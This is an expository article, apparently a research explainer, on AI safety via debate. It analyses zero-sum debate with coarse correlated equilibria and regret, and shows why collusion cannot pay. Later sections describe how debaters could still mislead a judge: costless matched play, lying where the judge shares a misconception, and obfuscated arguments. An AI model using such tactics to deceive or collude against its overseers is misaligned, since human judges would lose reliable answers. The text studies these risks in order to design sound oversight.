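# Zero-sum debate, coarse correlated equilibria and the effect of reward shaping

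## Debate as a game between two trained models

AI safety via debate is a proposed way of training AI systems on questions that their human supervisors cannot answer or check unaided. Two models argue about a question in front of a judge, and training rewards the one the judge prefers. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), then at OpenAI, set out the method in *AI safety via debate* to address a limit of existing training methods. People can demonstrate some tasks for a model to imitate, and they can score the results of others that they could not perform themselves, such as a simulated robot's backflip. Neither approach works when an answer contains a flaw too subtle for the person to notice. A second model could point out the flaw, but its criticism may also be flawed and need criticism in turn. In debate, the two models continue criticizing each other's arguments until they reach a point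 simple enough for the judge to decide.

Debate depends on neither model gaining from the other's success. Game theory gives exact conditions for this, based on the sum of the two rewards and the kind of play that training converges to.

### The protocol

The simplest version has five steps:

1. Both debaters receive a question.
2. Each debater states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
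4. The judge reads the whole exchange and picks a winner.
5. Each debater's reward is its chance of winning, so whatever one gains the other loses.

The judge may be a person or, to save human time, a model trained to predict a person's verdicts. Once training is over, users can stop after the second step and take the answer.

Irving and colleagues illustrate the idea with a question about where to go on vacation. One debater proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The judge leans towards Bali because it sounds warmer, until the first debater points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time. The second replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge sees a single line of argument rather than a full list of considerations for and against each place, and the verdict depends on where that argument ends.

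The zero-sum reward gives each debater a reason to look for the other's mistakes, because whatever one debater gains from a false statement, the other loses. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters when both act honestly, but decided that this would make matters worse. Nobody has a definition of honesty that the training process could check in advance, so the two models could collude by telling lies that sound consistent, and both would be rewarded. The zero-sum version also doesn't force either debater to defend a falsehood, because both may give the same answer and compete over who supports it better.

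Debate relies on the empirical claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. The 2018 paper supports this claim with a theoretical analogy and a small experiment. In the analogy, the judge is a fast algorithm whose running time grows polynomially with the length of the question. This judge can settle problems in the class NP by checking one model's answers. If two debaters play optimally, it can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory.

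In the experiment, the debaters saw a complete image of a handwritten digit, while the judge, an image classifier, saw only the pixels they revealed. The judge identified 59.4% of digits from six random pixels. When an honest debater and a liar took turns choosing the six pixels, the honest one won on 88.9% of images. The debaters were search algorithms with full access to the judge, so the 88.9% figure describes near-optimal play and doesn't show what strategies training would find.

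For training, Irving and colleagues proposed self-play, in which a model competes against a copy of itself, as in the systems that mastered Go and chess. Each improvement on one side makes the other side's task harder. Researchers have since applied the idea to language models, and *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports that judges became more accurate. But Irving and colleagues knew of no theory explaining why self-play should settle at optimal play, and they described a cycle that could prevent it. Both debaters learn to be honest, then forget how to catch lies because they no longer encounter any. One of them then goes back to lying and wins for a while. The available results on learning in games mostly avoid this difficulty by describing play averaged over all of training.

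### Strategies and payoffs

A strategy in this game is a debater's whole policy, a rule that gives a statement, or a distribution over statements, for every question and transcript the debater could face. One speech is a single output of that rule. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, defines each strategy as an entire program (formally an oracle Turing machine, which can query an outside source). It defines the first debater's payoff as the probability that the judge accepts its side, and the second's as one minus that probability.

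These payoffs always sum to one. Subtracting one half from each makes them sum to zero without changing any comparison between strategies. MacQueen (2023) notes in *A Proof that Coarse Correlated Equilibrium Implies Nash Equilibrium* that two-player constant-sum and zero-sum games are therefore strategically identical. When the first debater uses policy a and the second uses policy b, the verdict payoff v(a,b) is the first debater's probability of winning minus one half, averaged over questions and any randomness in the policies or the judge. The second debater gets −v(a,b).

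A debate of many turns can be treated as a game with one simultaneous move, in which each debater picks a policy. The game is then a table with a row for each of the first debater's policies, a column for each of the second's, and v(a,b) in the cells. The table is far too large to write down, but the standard definitions apply to it.

### Equilibria without a mediator

A toy debate illustrates the first few definitions. The second debater makes a case with two premises but has room to support only one. The first debater has room to attack only one premise, and it wins if it attacks the unsupported one.

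A mixed strategy is a random choice among policies. Here the first debater might attack premise one with probability 0.7 and premise two with probability 0.3. That is a poor strategy because an opponent who always defends premise one limits the first debater to a 30% chance of winning, a verdict payoff of −0.2.

A minimax strategy maximizes a player's expected payoff against the worst possible opponent, and that payoff is the value of the game. In the toy debate, the first debater's minimax strategy is to attack each premise half the time. The first debater then wins half the time whatever the second does, so the value is zero. Von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that the highest expected payoff the first debater can secure equals the lowest to which the second can limit it.

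A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies, randomized independently, in which neither player gains by changing only its own strategy. For example, the debaters are in a Nash equilibrium if each chooses between the premises with equal probability. Farina (2024) proves in the MIT lecture notes *Setting and equilibria* that the Nash equilibria of a two-player zero-sum game are exactly the pairs of minimax strategies. Any minimax strategy for one player therefore forms an equilibrium with any minimax strategy for the other, so each player can choose a strategy without guessing which equilibrium its opponent will play. Games with other payoffs generally lack this property.

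### Equilibria with a mediator

Independent randomizing is a strong assumption for two models that train together. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) lists the question of which solution concepts are correct for interactions between AIs as an open problem in its research agenda *Economic Theory and Game Theory*. Two weaker concepts do not assume independence. In both, a hypothetical mediator draws a pair of actions from a known joint distribution and privately recommends to each player its own action.

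In a correlated equilibrium, no player gains by deviating from the mediator's recommendation after seeing it. The usual example is a traffic light, where a driver who sees red infers that the cross traffic has green and prefers to stop. In a coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE), no player gains by committing to a fixed action before seeing the recommendation instead of committing to follow it. *Correlated optimin* (2026) makes the same distinction in timing.

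The gap between the two can be large. The following game comes from Moulin and Vial (1978), and Forges and Ray (2024) discuss it in *‘Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies’*. Each cell gives the row player's payoff, then the column player's.

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 4, 1 |
| Middle | 1, 4 | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Bottom | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 2, 7 |

The only correlated equilibrium, and so the only Nash equilibrium, is Top and Left, which pays each player 3. Suppose a mediator picks one of the three diagonal cells with equal probability. A row player who commits to following the mediator expects (3+7+2)/3 = 4. Committing to Top instead yields (3+1+4)/3 = 8/3, as does Middle, and Bottom yields 1. The column player has the same expected payoffs, so neither player gains by committing to a fixed action, and the distribution is a coarse correlated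 equilibrium (CCE). It is not a correlated equilibrium, because a row player told to play Bottom knows that the column player will play Right, and would switch to Top to get 4 instead of 2.

This example matters for debate partly because both players earn more than at the Nash equilibrium, which is what collusion would look like. They could not both do so if payoffs summed to zero. The row player also plays Bottom a third of the time, even though it is worse than Top in every column. *Axioms for Correlated Equilibrium* (2026) characterizes CCE partly by the requirement that a solution concept recommend a dominant action (one that is best whatever the others do) whenever a player has one, but this requirement still allows a good deal of play that looks foolish.

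In symbols, a joint distribution μ over pairs (a,b) is an ε-CCE if, for every fixed alternative a′ of the first player,

E_μ[u₁(a′,b)] − E_μ[u₁(a,b)] ≤ ε,

and likewise for the second player. Here u₁ and u₂ are the players' payoffs, which in pure debate are v and −v. An exact CCE has ε = 0.

*Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies* (Aumann, 1974) introduced play that depends on correlated private signals. In one of its examples, each player has an expected payoff of 5, compared with 14/3 in the best Nash equilibrium. In *Strategically zero-sum games*, Moulin and Vial (1978) asked in which games such correlation cannot improve on a Nash equilibrium. To do so, they relaxed Aumann's conditions to what is now called coarse correlated equilibrium. According to Forges and Ray, they presented it only as a simple extension of Aumann's scheme.

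James Hannan had arrived at the same set of distributions in 1957, before the concept of correlated equilibrium existed. He was studying regret and how well a player can do in a game repeated many times. Game theorists later rediscovered the set as the "Hannan set", and the word "coarse" dates from a 2004 book by Peyton Young.

### From low regret to coarse correlated equilibrium

External regret measures how much more a player would have earned on average by using its best single fixed strategy throughout. Over T rounds in which the players used (a₁,b₁), …, (a_T,b_T), the first player's average regret is

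max over a′ of (1/T) Σₜ u₁(a′,bₜ) − (1/T) Σₜ u₁(aₜ,bₜ).

If a debater won 50% of its training debates, and the best single policy would have won 58% against the same sequence of opponents, the debater's average regret is 0.08. This comparison holds the opponents' play fixed, ignoring how they might have reacted to the other policy. In *A General Class of Adaptive Strategies*, Hart and Mas-Colell describe Hannan's condition as a guarantee that, in the long run, a player's average payoff is at least as high as the payoff from the best reply to the other players' observed frequencies of play.

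Suppose now that both players' average regret is at most ε. Let μ be their time-averaged joint play: pick one of the T rounds at random and use the pair of strategies from that round. Then, for any fixed a′,

1. E_μ[u₁(a,b)] = (1/T) Σₜ u₁(aₜ,bₜ), the payoff the player actually averaged;
2. E_μ[u₁(a′,b)] = (1/T) Σₜ u₁(a′,bₜ), what a′ would have averaged;
3. the second minus the first is at most the player's regret, hence at most ε.

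The same argument applies to the second player, so μ is an ε-CCE. The argument assumes nothing about the payoffs, and the textbook *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) gives it for games that are not zero-sum. *Hardness of Independent Learning and Sparse Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games* (2023) states the corresponding result for games in which players act repeatedly in a changing state and measure regret against whole policies.

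Even without a mediator, players who randomize independently in every round can produce a correlated average, because both of their strategies change over time and the round number serves as the shared signal that a mediator would otherwise provide. In the game above, two learners who moved in step through the three diagonal cells would each average 4, while no fixed action would have earned more than 8/3. They would have no regret but would be far from the Nash equilibrium. Some algorithms may avoid such a path, but the regret condition alone does not rule it out.

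*Approximating Nash Equilibria in General-Sum Games via Meta-Learning* (2025) states that regret minimizers are guaranteed to reach a Nash equilibrium only in two-player zero-sum games. In other games, they are guaranteed to reach only a coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE). The two notions are nearly equivalent in two-player zero-sum games because, as MacQueen proves, each player's marginal strategy in a CCE is a minimax strategy.

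### Very large strategy sets

Algorithms with vanishing average regret have existed since Hannan, but their guarantees weaken as the number of strategies grows. The Hedge algorithm keeps a weight for each strategy and shifts weight towards those that have done well. Its total regret over T rounds with K strategies is of order √(T log K) if the player learns after each round what every strategy would have earned. In a December 2023 talk, *AI Safety by Debate via Regret Minimization*, the Princeton computer scientist Elad Hazan estimated that a debate has perhaps 2^1000 strategies and said that none of the algorithms in his own book on the subject were useful at that size.

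In *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (2023), Chen, Chen and colleagues, including Hazan, made an early attempt to treat debate as regret minimization over such sets. Their actions are all N = 2^n sentences of length n, and they look for algorithms whose regret and computing time per round grow only with the logarithm of N. This is impossible without further assumptions, so they assume an oracle, a stand-in for a capable language model, that searches the set of sentences in a single step.

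The achievable regret depends on the type of oracle. A pure oracle returns the best response to everything the opponent has played so far. An earlier lower bound shows that efficient algorithms with only this oracle still have regret of order √N, which is too large to be a useful guarantee when N = 2^1000. A smooth oracle adds random noise to each action's past total before picking the highest. Follow-the-Perturbed-Leader, a known method, uses one smooth-oracle call per round and achieves expected regret of order √(T ln N). Ignoring constants, it needs roughly 280,000 rounds to reach an average regret of 0.05 with N = 2^1000. Chen and colleagues add an algorithm that also controls internal regret, the gain from replacing one action with another every time it was played. Low internal regret leads to a correlated equilibrium, which is a stronger condition than a coarse correlated equilibrium.

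The oracle is a strong assumption. The analysis counts drawing separate noise for 2^1000 sentences and finding the maximum as one unit of time, though no computer can do this by enumeration. Moving from sentences to policies adds a further difficulty. A policy for answering just one opposing statement must assign a reply to each of 2^n possible statements, so there are 2^(n·2^n) deterministic policies. The logarithm of that number is exponential in n, so a bound in ln N is no longer small.

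Chen and colleagues also tested the idea on 100 reading-comprehension questions, with GPT-3.5 as both debaters and judge. The judge chose the correct answer more often when the debaters sampled their statements at random and saw noisy versions of the judge's scores (p = 0.045, one-tailed). They did not train the debaters, so the experiment is better evidence for adding noise to a debate than for any claim about regret. They describe their model as only a starting point, and Hazan said in the talk that the algorithm was not yet practical.

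It therefore remains an assumption that language model training has low regret. Developers adjust a network's weights by gradient steps, seeing the rewards only of debates that took place, and no theorem bounds how far the result falls short of the best fixed policy. The theory shows only that if both debaters' average regret is at most ε, their average play is an ε-CCE. Developers could look for evidence against low regret by storing the opponents a debater met in training and training a fresh model against them. If the fresh model wins 60% of debates where the original won 50%, the original's average regret was at least 0.1. Failing to find such a model would be weaker evidence for low regret, since the search may have missed it.

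## Why low-regret debaters reach minimax strategies when rewards sum to a constant

If two debaters have low regret, their average joint play is an ε-CCE, whatever their rewards are. If the rewards also sum to a constant, each debater's average strategy is close to a minimax strategy, even if the two strategies changed together throughout training. MacQueen calls this result well known, and Kalogiannis and Panageas (2023) call it equilibrium collapse in *Zero-sum Polymatrix Markov Games*.

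### The theorem and its proof

Suppose the debaters receive v and −v, and let μ be an ε-CCE. Write x for the first debater's marginal in μ, y for the second's, and v* for the value of the game. Let v(a,y) be the expected payoff of policy a against an opponent who plays y, and v(x,b) the expected payoff of x against policy b. Then:

- x secures the first debater at least v* − 2ε against any opponent;
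- y limits the first debater to at most v* + 2ε;
- the first debater's expected payoff under μ is within ε of v*.

In an exact CCE, ε is zero and both marginals are minimax strategies.

The proof compares what each debater gets under μ with what it could get by committing to a fixed policy. Let V be the first debater's expected payoff under μ.

1. If the first debater commits to a policy a, it ignores the mediator's draw. The second debater still follows the draw, so its policies appear with the frequencies in y. The first debater therefore expects v(a,y), and its largest possible gain from committing is g₁ = max_a v(a,y) − V.
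2. If the second debater commits to b, it faces only x and expects −v(x,b) instead of −V. Its largest possible gain is g₂ = V − min_b v(x,b).
3. Adding the two gains cancels V: g₁ + g₂ = max_a v(a,y) − min_b v(x,b).
4. In an ε-CCE neither gain exceeds ε, so the right-hand side is at most 2ε.
5. The value v* lies between the two terms on the right. No strategy of the second debater can hold the first below v*, so max_a v(a,y) ≥ v*. The first debater cannot secure more than v*, so min_b v(x,b) ≤ v*. Since the two terms are at most 2ε apart, each is within 2ε of v*, which proves the first two claims.
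6. Finally, g₁ ≤ ε gives V ≥ v* − ε, and g₂ ≤ ε gives V ≤ v* + ε.

The correlation between the debaters affects only V, and V disappears in step 3 because whatever one debater receives the other loses. The remaining terms depend only on the marginals.

The right-hand side of step 3 is the exploitability gap of x and y, also called the duality gap or Nash gap. *Thompson Sampling for Learning in Zero-Sum Games* (2026) describes it as the sum of the two players' gains from switching to a best response when they play x and y independently. The gap is never negative, because a best response does at least as well as the current strategy, and it is zero only at a Nash equilibrium. If the gap is at most 2ε, then (x,y) is a 2ε-Nash equilibrium, meaning neither player can gain more than 2ε by deviating. *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Self-Play* (Bai, Jin and Yu, 2020) splits the same gap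 into the amounts by which each player's guarantee falls short of the game's value.

MacQueen also starts from the fact that a deviating player faces only the other player's marginal distribution. MacQueen then shows that removing the correlation changes each player's payoff by at most ε, and uses two cases to deduce that neither player can gain more than 2ε from a further deviation. Adding the two players' gains instead shows that their sum is at most 2ε, which is a slightly stronger result.

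The toy debate about two premises shows that the factor of two is necessary. Suppose the second debater supports premise one 60% of the time and the first attacks each premise half the time, but their choices are correlated so that the first wins 55% of debates. The first could win 60% by always attacking premise two. The second could reduce the first debater's win rate to 50% by always supporting the same premise. Each can gain 0.05, so this is a 0.05-CCE. If they chose independently at the same rates, the first would win 50% of debates and could gain 0.10 by always attacking premise two.

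### The regret-sum identity

For play averaged over training, g₁ and g₂ are the debaters' average regrets. Step 3 then becomes an exact formula for how exploitable the average strategies are:

exploitability gap = first debater's average regret + second debater's average regret.

*Scale-Invariant Regret Matching and Online Learning with Optimal Convergence* (Zhang, Anagnostides and Sandholm, 2025) states the identity in this form, and *Fast and Furious Symmetric Learning in Zero-Sum Games* (2025) derives it in a few lines. If one debater has an average regret of 0.01 and the other 0.08, the gap is exactly 0.09. One debater's regret can be negative, because a debater that changes policy at the right moments may score higher than any fixed policy would have. The two regrets must still sum to at least zero, so if one is −0.05, the other is at least 0.05.

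The identity also determines how quickly average play approaches equilibrium. If total regret grows like √T over T rounds, the gap shrinks like 1/√T, and reducing it tenfold takes a hundred times as many rounds. Zhang and colleagues give an algorithm whose total regret stays bounded when both players use it, so the gap shrinks like 1/T. Like Hedge, their algorithm needs feedback on every strategy after each round, which debate training does not provide.

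### Why collusion cannot pay

The first debater can guarantee a payoff of v* by playing a minimax strategy, whatever the second does, and the second can likewise guarantee −v*. Because payoffs sum to zero in every debate, a joint plan that gives the first debater more than v* must give the second less than −v*, and the second would do better to abandon it. *Correlated optimin* proves that every correlated equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game yields exactly the game's value, and that no joint distribution can make one player better off without making the other worse off.

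In the game from Moulin and Vial, a mediator could give both players more only because the total payoff varies from cell to cell.

If a debater that concedes loses to any serious argument, training that achieves low regret cannot settle into a pattern where debaters trade wins by taking turns conceding. In an evenly matched game, this pattern gives each debater a 50% win rate, the same as if both played to win. But a debater that used a minimax strategy throughout would win every debate its opponent conceded and at least half the rest, for a total of at least 75%. Each debater's average regret is therefore at least 0.25.

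A debater also can't do better through correlated play than through independent play unless the other accepts an equal loss, because their rewards sum to a constant. Zhang and Sandholm (2021) note in *Finding and Certifying (Near-)Optimal Strategies in Black-Box Extensive-Form Games* that at least one player can always switch to playing independently without losing anything.

### A game of honesty and checking

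In the following game, debater A either argues honestly or lies, and debater B either checks the argument or passes. The table gives A's payoff, and B gets the negative of it.

| | Check (C) | Pass (P) |
|---|---|---|
| Honest (H) | +1 | 0 |
| Lie (L) | −1 | +1 |

B loses if it challenges an honest argument and wins if it catches a lie. If A lies and B doesn't check, A wins. There is no separate penalty for checking here.

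Suppose A is honest with probability p. If B checks, A's expected reward is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1. If B passes, it is 1 − p. A's guaranteed expected reward is the smaller of these, which is largest when they are equal, at p = 2/3. A's expected reward is then 1/3 whatever B does.

If B checks with probability q, A expects q from honesty and (1 − q) − q = 1 − 2q from lying. B minimizes the larger of these by choosing q = 1/3, which makes both equal 1/3, so the value of the game is 1/3. A's only minimax strategy is to be honest two thirds of the time and lie the other third, and B's is to check one third of the time.

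By the theorem, any CCE must have these marginals. Let t be the probability that A is honest and B checks. The marginals then determine the other three cells:

| | Check | Pass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | t | 2/3 − t | 2/3 |
| Lie | 1/3 − t | t | 1/3 |
| Total | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 |

A's expected payoff is t − (1/3 − t) + t = 3t − 1/3. The theorem also requires this to equal the game's value, 1/3, so t = 2/9. This is 2/3 × 1/3, the probability of the same cell when A and B randomize independently, and the other cells match independent play too. This game therefore has only one CCE, although other zero-sum games can have correlated CCEs with the same expected payoffs.

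In an attempt at collusion with t = 1/3, B passes every time A lies and checks only honest arguments. A's payoff rises to 2/3 and B's falls to −2/3. B could get −1/3 by committing to check every time, so B has a reason to leave the arrangement. At the other extreme, t = 0, B catches every lie and A's payoff is −1/3, but A could get 1/3 by always being honest.

The game can also cycle in the way that worried Irving and colleagues, with A going back to lying once B stops checking. Suppose each cycle takes nine rounds: two with unchecked lies, one in which B catches a lie, two with checked honest arguments and four with unchecked honest ones. A is honest in six of the nine rounds and B checks in three. A earns (−1 + 2 + 2)/9 = 1/3 per round, and no fixed strategy would have earned either player more, so both have zero regret. Their average strategies are exactly minimax, although play never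 converges.

In an approximate equilibrium, the frequencies can differ from their minimax values. In a 0.05-CCE, A's marginal strategy must guarantee a payoff of at least 1/3 − 0.1, or about 0.23, so A must be honest between roughly 62% and 77% of the time. The theorem limits the payoff a strategy guarantees, but how close the strategy must be to minimax play depends on the game.

### Where the proof needs each premise

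The proof assumes a two-player game in which the payoffs sum to a constant and both players have small regret. It doesn't assume that the judge is accurate or that the debaters act independently.

Steps 1 and 2 rely on there being only two players. A debater who ignores the mediator and deviates faces a single opponent, whose play is then uncorrelated with anyone else's. With three players, the deviator would face two opponents who might still coordinate. The theorem cannot hold for three players in general, because any two-player game becomes a three-player zero-sum game if we add a player who makes no choices and receives whatever payoff brings the total to zero.

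Kalogiannis and Panageas construct an example with such a bystander. Two players can each gain 1/20 from an action, but both lose heavily if they take it together. A shared signal lets them take turns, and each expects 1/20 overall. If they randomize independently with the same frequencies, each expects −13/160 and would do better by never taking the action and getting zero. Their marginals are therefore not a Nash equilibrium. The collapse still holds with more players if all interactions are between pairs and one player controls how the game moves on from each state.

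A debate has only two players as long as the judge follows a fixed rule, even if the judge makes random errors. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* extends the result, with an added error term, to games whose payoffs are redrawn each round from a fixed distribution. The debaters then approach an equilibrium of the game with average payoffs. A judge that trains alongside the debaters to maximize its own reward is a third player, so the theorem no longer applies.

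The constant sum is what makes V cancel in step 3. For general payoffs u₁ and u₂, the sum of the gains is

g₁ + g₂ = max_a u₁(a,y) + max_b u₂(x,b) − E_μ[u₁ + u₂].

The last term now depends on the correlation, and a joint distribution that gives both players high rewards can make the sum of the gains small or even negative. In Moulin and Vial's game, committing to the best fixed action lowers each player's expected reward by 4/3, so the two gains add to −8/3. Yet the marginals are not a Nash equilibrium, because if both players choose uniformly and independently, each expects 19/9 and could get 8/3 by switching. A negative sum of regrets could therefore be evidence of a common interest between debaters, since the sum cannot be negative when rewards sum to a constant. An incomplete search for better policies could also produce a negative estimate.

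Step 4 uses the assumption that both debaters have small regret. If only one does, the textbook's weaker theorem still guarantees that debater nearly the value of the game on average, but its strategy may be far from minimax. In the checking game, suppose B always passes. A can lie every time, earn 1 per round and have no regret. A's average strategy is then to always lie, which guarantees A only −1. B has a regret of 2, which is also the exploitability gap.

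*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar failure in a model where the debaters must also learn how the judge decides. In each round, a Proposer answers a yes-or-no question and defends the answer, a Responder argues against it, and exactly one of them loses. The Responder's regret excludes rounds in which the Proposer's argument was irrefutable, since no reply could have won. An irrefutable answer is correct in this model, so wrong answers occur only in the remaining rounds. Because every round has one loser, the number of remaining rounds equals the sum of the two regrets, and the number of wrong answers is at most that sum.

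That limit is useful only if the Responder's regret is small. A Responder that minimizes its worst-case number of losses has no reason to try, because the Proposer might be irrefutable in every round, so every Responder strategy has the same worst case. In one of the paper's examples, such a Responder lets wrong answers stand in at least a quarter of all rounds on average. A Responder that minimizes regret reduces the expected number of these rounds to at most 1.5, however long the debate runs. Low regret may also be impossible to achieve. In another example, debaters that minimize worst-case regret can still be wrong in half the rounds, while debaters that cooperate to learn the judge's rule make at most one mistake.

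### Debates with many turns

Reinforcement learning researchers usually model multi-turn games as Markov games, in which play moves through a series of states and the players choose actions in each. In a debate, the state is the question and the transcript so far, and the only reward comes with the verdict. Since a strategy in the verdict game is already a whole policy, the proof above covers debates of any fixed length. Zhang and Sandholm state the same result for multi-turn games with perfect recall, where players never forget what they have seen or done. The factor of two does not appear when ε measures the total gap.

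In these games, it matters how a debater carries out its average strategy. This strategy, the marginal, is a random choice among whole policies. A developer could implement it by saving many versions of a debater during training, picking one at random and using it for an entire debate. Picking a new version at every turn would be a different strategy, in which one version might recommend Alaska and the next might start arguing for Bali. Averaging the networks' weights would also give a different strategy, and the theorem gives no guarantee for it. A single policy with perfect recall can reproduce the original mixture by giving more weight, at each turn, to the versions that were more likely to have made its earlier statements.

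Kalogiannis and Panageas prove that CCEs collapse to Nash equilibria for joint policies that draw a new pair of actions in every state, with probabilities that depend only on the state and the time step. Each player's Nash policy is their marginal of the joint policy, taken state by state. Earlier draws give a deviating player no information about the next draw beyond the current state, so that player faces exactly the other's marginal policy. The payoff comparison then works as before, and an ε-CCE again yields a 2ε-Nash equilibrium.

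The theorem does not show how to achieve low regret, which is the harder problem. Bai and colleagues prove that finding a best response to a fixed opponent in a Markov game can be as hard as learning parity with noise, which computer scientists believe has no efficient solution. If so, no efficient algorithm can guarantee low regret against every opponent in these games. This also limits what developers can learn by training a fresh model against stored opponents.

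Some algorithms reach equilibrium without such a guarantee. *V-Learning* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2021) gives each player a separate learning rule for every state and time step. When both players run the method independently, it outputs a pair of policies that is an ε-approximate Nash equilibrium. The number of games it needs grows, up to logarithmic factors, as H⁵SA/ε², where H is the number of steps, S the number of states and A the larger player's number of actions. The obstacle for debate is S, because even with only 1,024 possible statements per turn, a six-turn debate has about 10¹⁵ possible transcripts before the last turn. A language model has to generalize to transcripts it has never seen, which the analysis does not cover.

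Designers of debate protocols nonetheless rely on convergence of this kind. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) studies a variant in which one model, the prover, defends claims and another estimates how likely they are to be true. It assumes that training converges to a Stackelberg equilibrium, where one player commits to a strategy and the other responds as well as it can. In a zero-sum game, a player who can randomize loses nothing by committing first, because a minimax strategy is already chosen against the opponent's best response. Under the paper's conditions on the evidence and on what the models know, the prover gives the correct answer with probability at least 1 − 5ε. If the models cannot break an argument into claims that meet those conditions, the prover's expected payoff falls below a known threshold, so developers can tell from the payoff whether training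 has succeeded.

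## What the zero-sum result does not rule out

The collapse theorem shows that two debaters with low regret cannot gain from collusion when their rewards sum to a constant. They may still coordinate in ways that do not lower either one's reward. The theorem also leaves open whether winning play is honest, whether training produces low regret, and whether the final model behaves like the average over training.

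### Coordination that costs nothing

The theorem constrains each debater's marginal distribution over strategies, but the judge sees the debaters' joint play. Suppose each debater can argue from precedent, from statistics or from mechanism (an explanation of how something works). The judge finds statistics more convincing than precedent, mechanism more convincing than statistics, and precedent more convincing than mechanism. The game is therefore rock-paper-scissors, with 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a tie. The table gives the first debater's payoff.

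| | Precedent | Statistics | Mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precedent | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| Statistics | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| Mechanism | −1 | +1 | 0 |

The only minimax strategy is to choose each line a third of the time, and the value of the game is zero. Suppose the debaters always choose the same line as each other, using each line in a third of their debates. Every debate is a tie, so both get zero. A debater that commits to one line still faces all three lines equally often, so its expected payoff is also zero. Neither debater gains by committing, so this matched play is an exact CCE with minimax marginals.

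Under matched play, the judge never sees two different lines clash. If each line has a weakness exposed only by the line that beats it, independent play exposes a weakness in two out of three debates, and matched play exposes none. Drawing the six unmatched pairs equally often is also a CCE, so the theorem allows any rate of clashes in this game from 0% to 100%.

Matched play is not a correlated equilibrium. A debater told to argue from precedent can infer that its opponent will do the same, and would win by switching to statistics. Garrido-Merchán (2026) uses this example in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* to separate correlated from coarse correlated equilibria, and notes that the game's only correlated equilibrium gives all nine cells equal probability. An opponent can never hold a debater below the value of the game, so a debater that best responds to each recommendation gets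 at least the value after every one. Its average payoff equals the value, so it gets exactly the value each time. The opponent's play given any recommendation must therefore be minimax, which here means uniform, so a debater learns nothing about its opponent's choice from its own recommendation.

The lecture notes *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) state that Nash, correlated and coarse correlated equilibria coincide in two-player zero-sum games. The three-line game shows that their marginals and payoffs coincide, but their joint distributions of play need not.

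Swap regret would detect the matching. It is a version of internal regret in which a player can replace every action at once, each with its own substitute. In matched play, a debater who replaced every line with the one that beats it would win every debate, so each debater has an average swap regret of 1 and an external regret of zero.

Low swap regret takes more rounds to reach than low external regret. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* gives bounds of 2√(ln k / n) for external regret and 2√(k ln k / n) for swap regret, with k actions, n rounds and payoffs between 0 and 1. With 1,000 actions, the first bound falls to 0.05 after about 11,000 rounds and the second after about 11 million. The extra factor of k makes the second bound useless when the actions are all possible speeches.

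Matched play can be a CCE only for choices that debaters make before they can see each other's, such as simultaneous opening statements. If the second debater reads the first one's opening before choosing a line, the fixed policy "reply with whatever beats it" wins every debate. External regret includes that policy among the alternatives, so matched play would no longer be a CCE. Two copies of one network can match on simultaneous choices without exchanging any signal, because training changes both together.

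Debaters can therefore still collude under zero-sum rewards, but they gain nothing by it. Both get zero whether they match or compete, so the verdict reward gives them no reason to start matching. It also gives them no reason to stop unless they can predict each other's choice.

### When minimax play is honest

A minimax strategy is a good way to win, and whether it is also honest depends on the judge. In the answer game, each debater gives either a true answer (T) or a false one (F). A true answer earns the honesty margin m against a false one, and equal answers tie. The first debater's payoffs are:

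| | T | F |
|---|---|---|
| T | 0 | m |
| F | −m | 0 |

The verdict payoff is the probability of winning minus one half, so if truth beats falsehood 60% of the time, m is 0.1. For any ε-CCE, let f₁ and f₂ be the rates at which the two debaters give false answers, and let V be the first debater's expected payoff.

1. By committing to T, the first debater would expect mf₂, so mf₂ − V ≤ ε.
2. By committing to T, the second would expect mf₁ instead of −V, so mf₁ + V ≤ ε.
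3. Adding the two gives m(f₁ + f₂) ≤ 2ε.

If m is positive, the average rate of false answers, (f₁ + f₂)/2, is therefore at most ε/m. In this small game, V equals m(f₂ − f₁), so the same bound holds for each debater separately. The bound on the average also holds in richer games where each debater has a truthful policy that earns at least m against any false answer and at least zero against any true one.

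The bound on false answers depends as much on the margin m as on the regret ε. With ε = 0.01, a margin of 0.1 limits false answers to 10%, but a margin of 0.02 limits them only to 50%. In Irving and colleagues' digit experiment, the honest debater won on 88.9% of images, a margin of about 0.39, which would keep false answers below 3% with the same ε. If m is zero, there is no bound. If m is negative, false answers win on average, and the same derivation with true and false answers exchanged shows that true answers become rare.

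A positive average margin for truth also does not ensure that every answer is truthful. Suppose truth has a margin of 0.1 on 90% of questions and −0.1 on the other 10%, perhaps because the judge shares a common misconception. The average margin is 0.08, but a debater that can tell the two kinds of question apart does best by answering truthfully on the first kind and falsely on the second. In an exact equilibrium, 10% of its answers are false, and more training makes it follow this pattern more reliably.

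### Prover-estimator debate

The margin also depends on what the debaters can compute. A dishonest debater may present an argument that both sides know is flawed but neither can fault at any specific step. Beth Barnes described this as the obfuscated arguments problem in 2020. For example, a debater claims that a large number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. The debater divides the possible factors into intervals and claims that no interval contains a factor. The opponent can use a fast test to show that the number is not prime, but finding the false subclaim requires factoring the number, and nobody knows an efficient way to do that. The dishonest debater then escapes refutation, and m may fall to zero or below.

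*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* changes the rules so that the second debater does not have to find the flaw. In outline:

1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator gives a probability that the answer is yes.
2. The prover receives a small reward if a random draw from that probability agrees with its answer.
3. The prover says whether the estimator's latest probability is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the claim into q subclaims.
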